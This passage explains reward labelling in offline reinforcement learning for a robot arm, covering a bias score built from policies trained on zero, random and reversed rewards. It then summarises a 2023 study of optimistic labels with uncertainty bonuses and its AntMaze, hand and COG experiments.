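Li and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely train on false rewards as well as true ones. They propose a score for how far a dataset favours good behaviour regardless of its labels:

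$$\text{estimated bias}=\frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{reversed}}),\,0\}}$$

Here $\hat J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return, and the other terms are the true returns of policies trained on the three false labellings. If the estimated best return is 100 and the lowest return among the three policies is 90, the score is 10. If the lowest return is 50, the score is 2.

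Calculating this score requires live tests or a simulator, but the owners of the robot arm can run a simpler check offline. They can train one policy with zero labelling and another with every reward set to zero, then compare the actions the two policies choose in the recorded states. If the actions are nearly the same, the true rewards have had little influence. If they differ, the rewards have changed the policy, though not necessarily for the better.

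### Optimistic labels when the robot can explore

Pessimistic labels make sense when the robot can't test its mistakes, but optimistic labels may work better if it can practise. *Accelerating Exploration with Unlabeled Prior Data* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies a robot that has unlabelled recordings of its environment but no rewards for the new task until it tries the task itself.

Suppose the arm has not yet opened the drawer. With minimum-reward labels, its old recordings and its own attempts all have a reward of zero, so it has no reason to try one recorded route over another. The method therefore gives the old recordings optimistic labels:

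$$\hat r(s,a)=r_\theta(s,a)+\frac1L\,\big\lVert f_\phi(s,a)-\bar f(s,a)\big\rVert^2$$

The first term is a reward prediction learned from the robot's own attempts. The second is a bonus for unfamiliar steps, based on the difference between the $L$ outputs of two networks. One network stays fixed, and the other learns to match it on the steps the robot has tried. The networks usually still disagree on steps it hasn't tried, so those steps get a larger bonus.

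Suppose an old recording shows the arm reaching for the drawer handle, with a predicted reward of 0 and an uncertainty bonus of 0.3. The policy learns to try this movement. If the attempt earns nothing, the bonus shrinks and the arm tries movements from other recordings. If the drawer opens, the reward model learns from the success. This method adds uncertainty to the predicted reward so that the robot will test the movement, whereas PDS subtracts it because it can't correct an overestimate offline.

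Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on six AntMaze tasks, three tasks with a simulated hand and three image-based tasks from *COG*. They removed all rewards from the recordings, then drew half of each training batch from these recordings. Optimistic labels gave results close to those with true rewards on the mazes and the hand tasks, but the gap was larger on the image tasks.

They also adapted zero labelling as a baseline, giving every prior step the task's minimum reward. In AntMaze this was −1, because their version gave 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere. They show this baseline's results only in plots, but report that optimistic labelling was the only method that largely matched performance with true rewards.

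Plain reward prediction did poorly in AntMaze but was competitive on the hand tasks, where the recordings were closer to the target behaviour. The bonus also mattered with IQL, since no IQL run on the medium mazes succeeded without it.

In another test, the researchers deleted all recorded movements up or to the right, toward the goal, in a large maze. Training with true rewards on the remaining recordings failed, but optimistic labels worked well because the ant could discover the missing movements itself. When the researchers deleted the recordings around the goal instead, optimistic labels alone never led to success because the bonus applied only to recorded steps. Adding a similar bonus to the ant's own experience solved this problem.

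The optimistic labels had little advantage when good demonstrations were plentiful. With 100 times as many recordings for the *COG* tasks, a method that began its attempts with an imitation policy closely matched the results obtained with true rewards.
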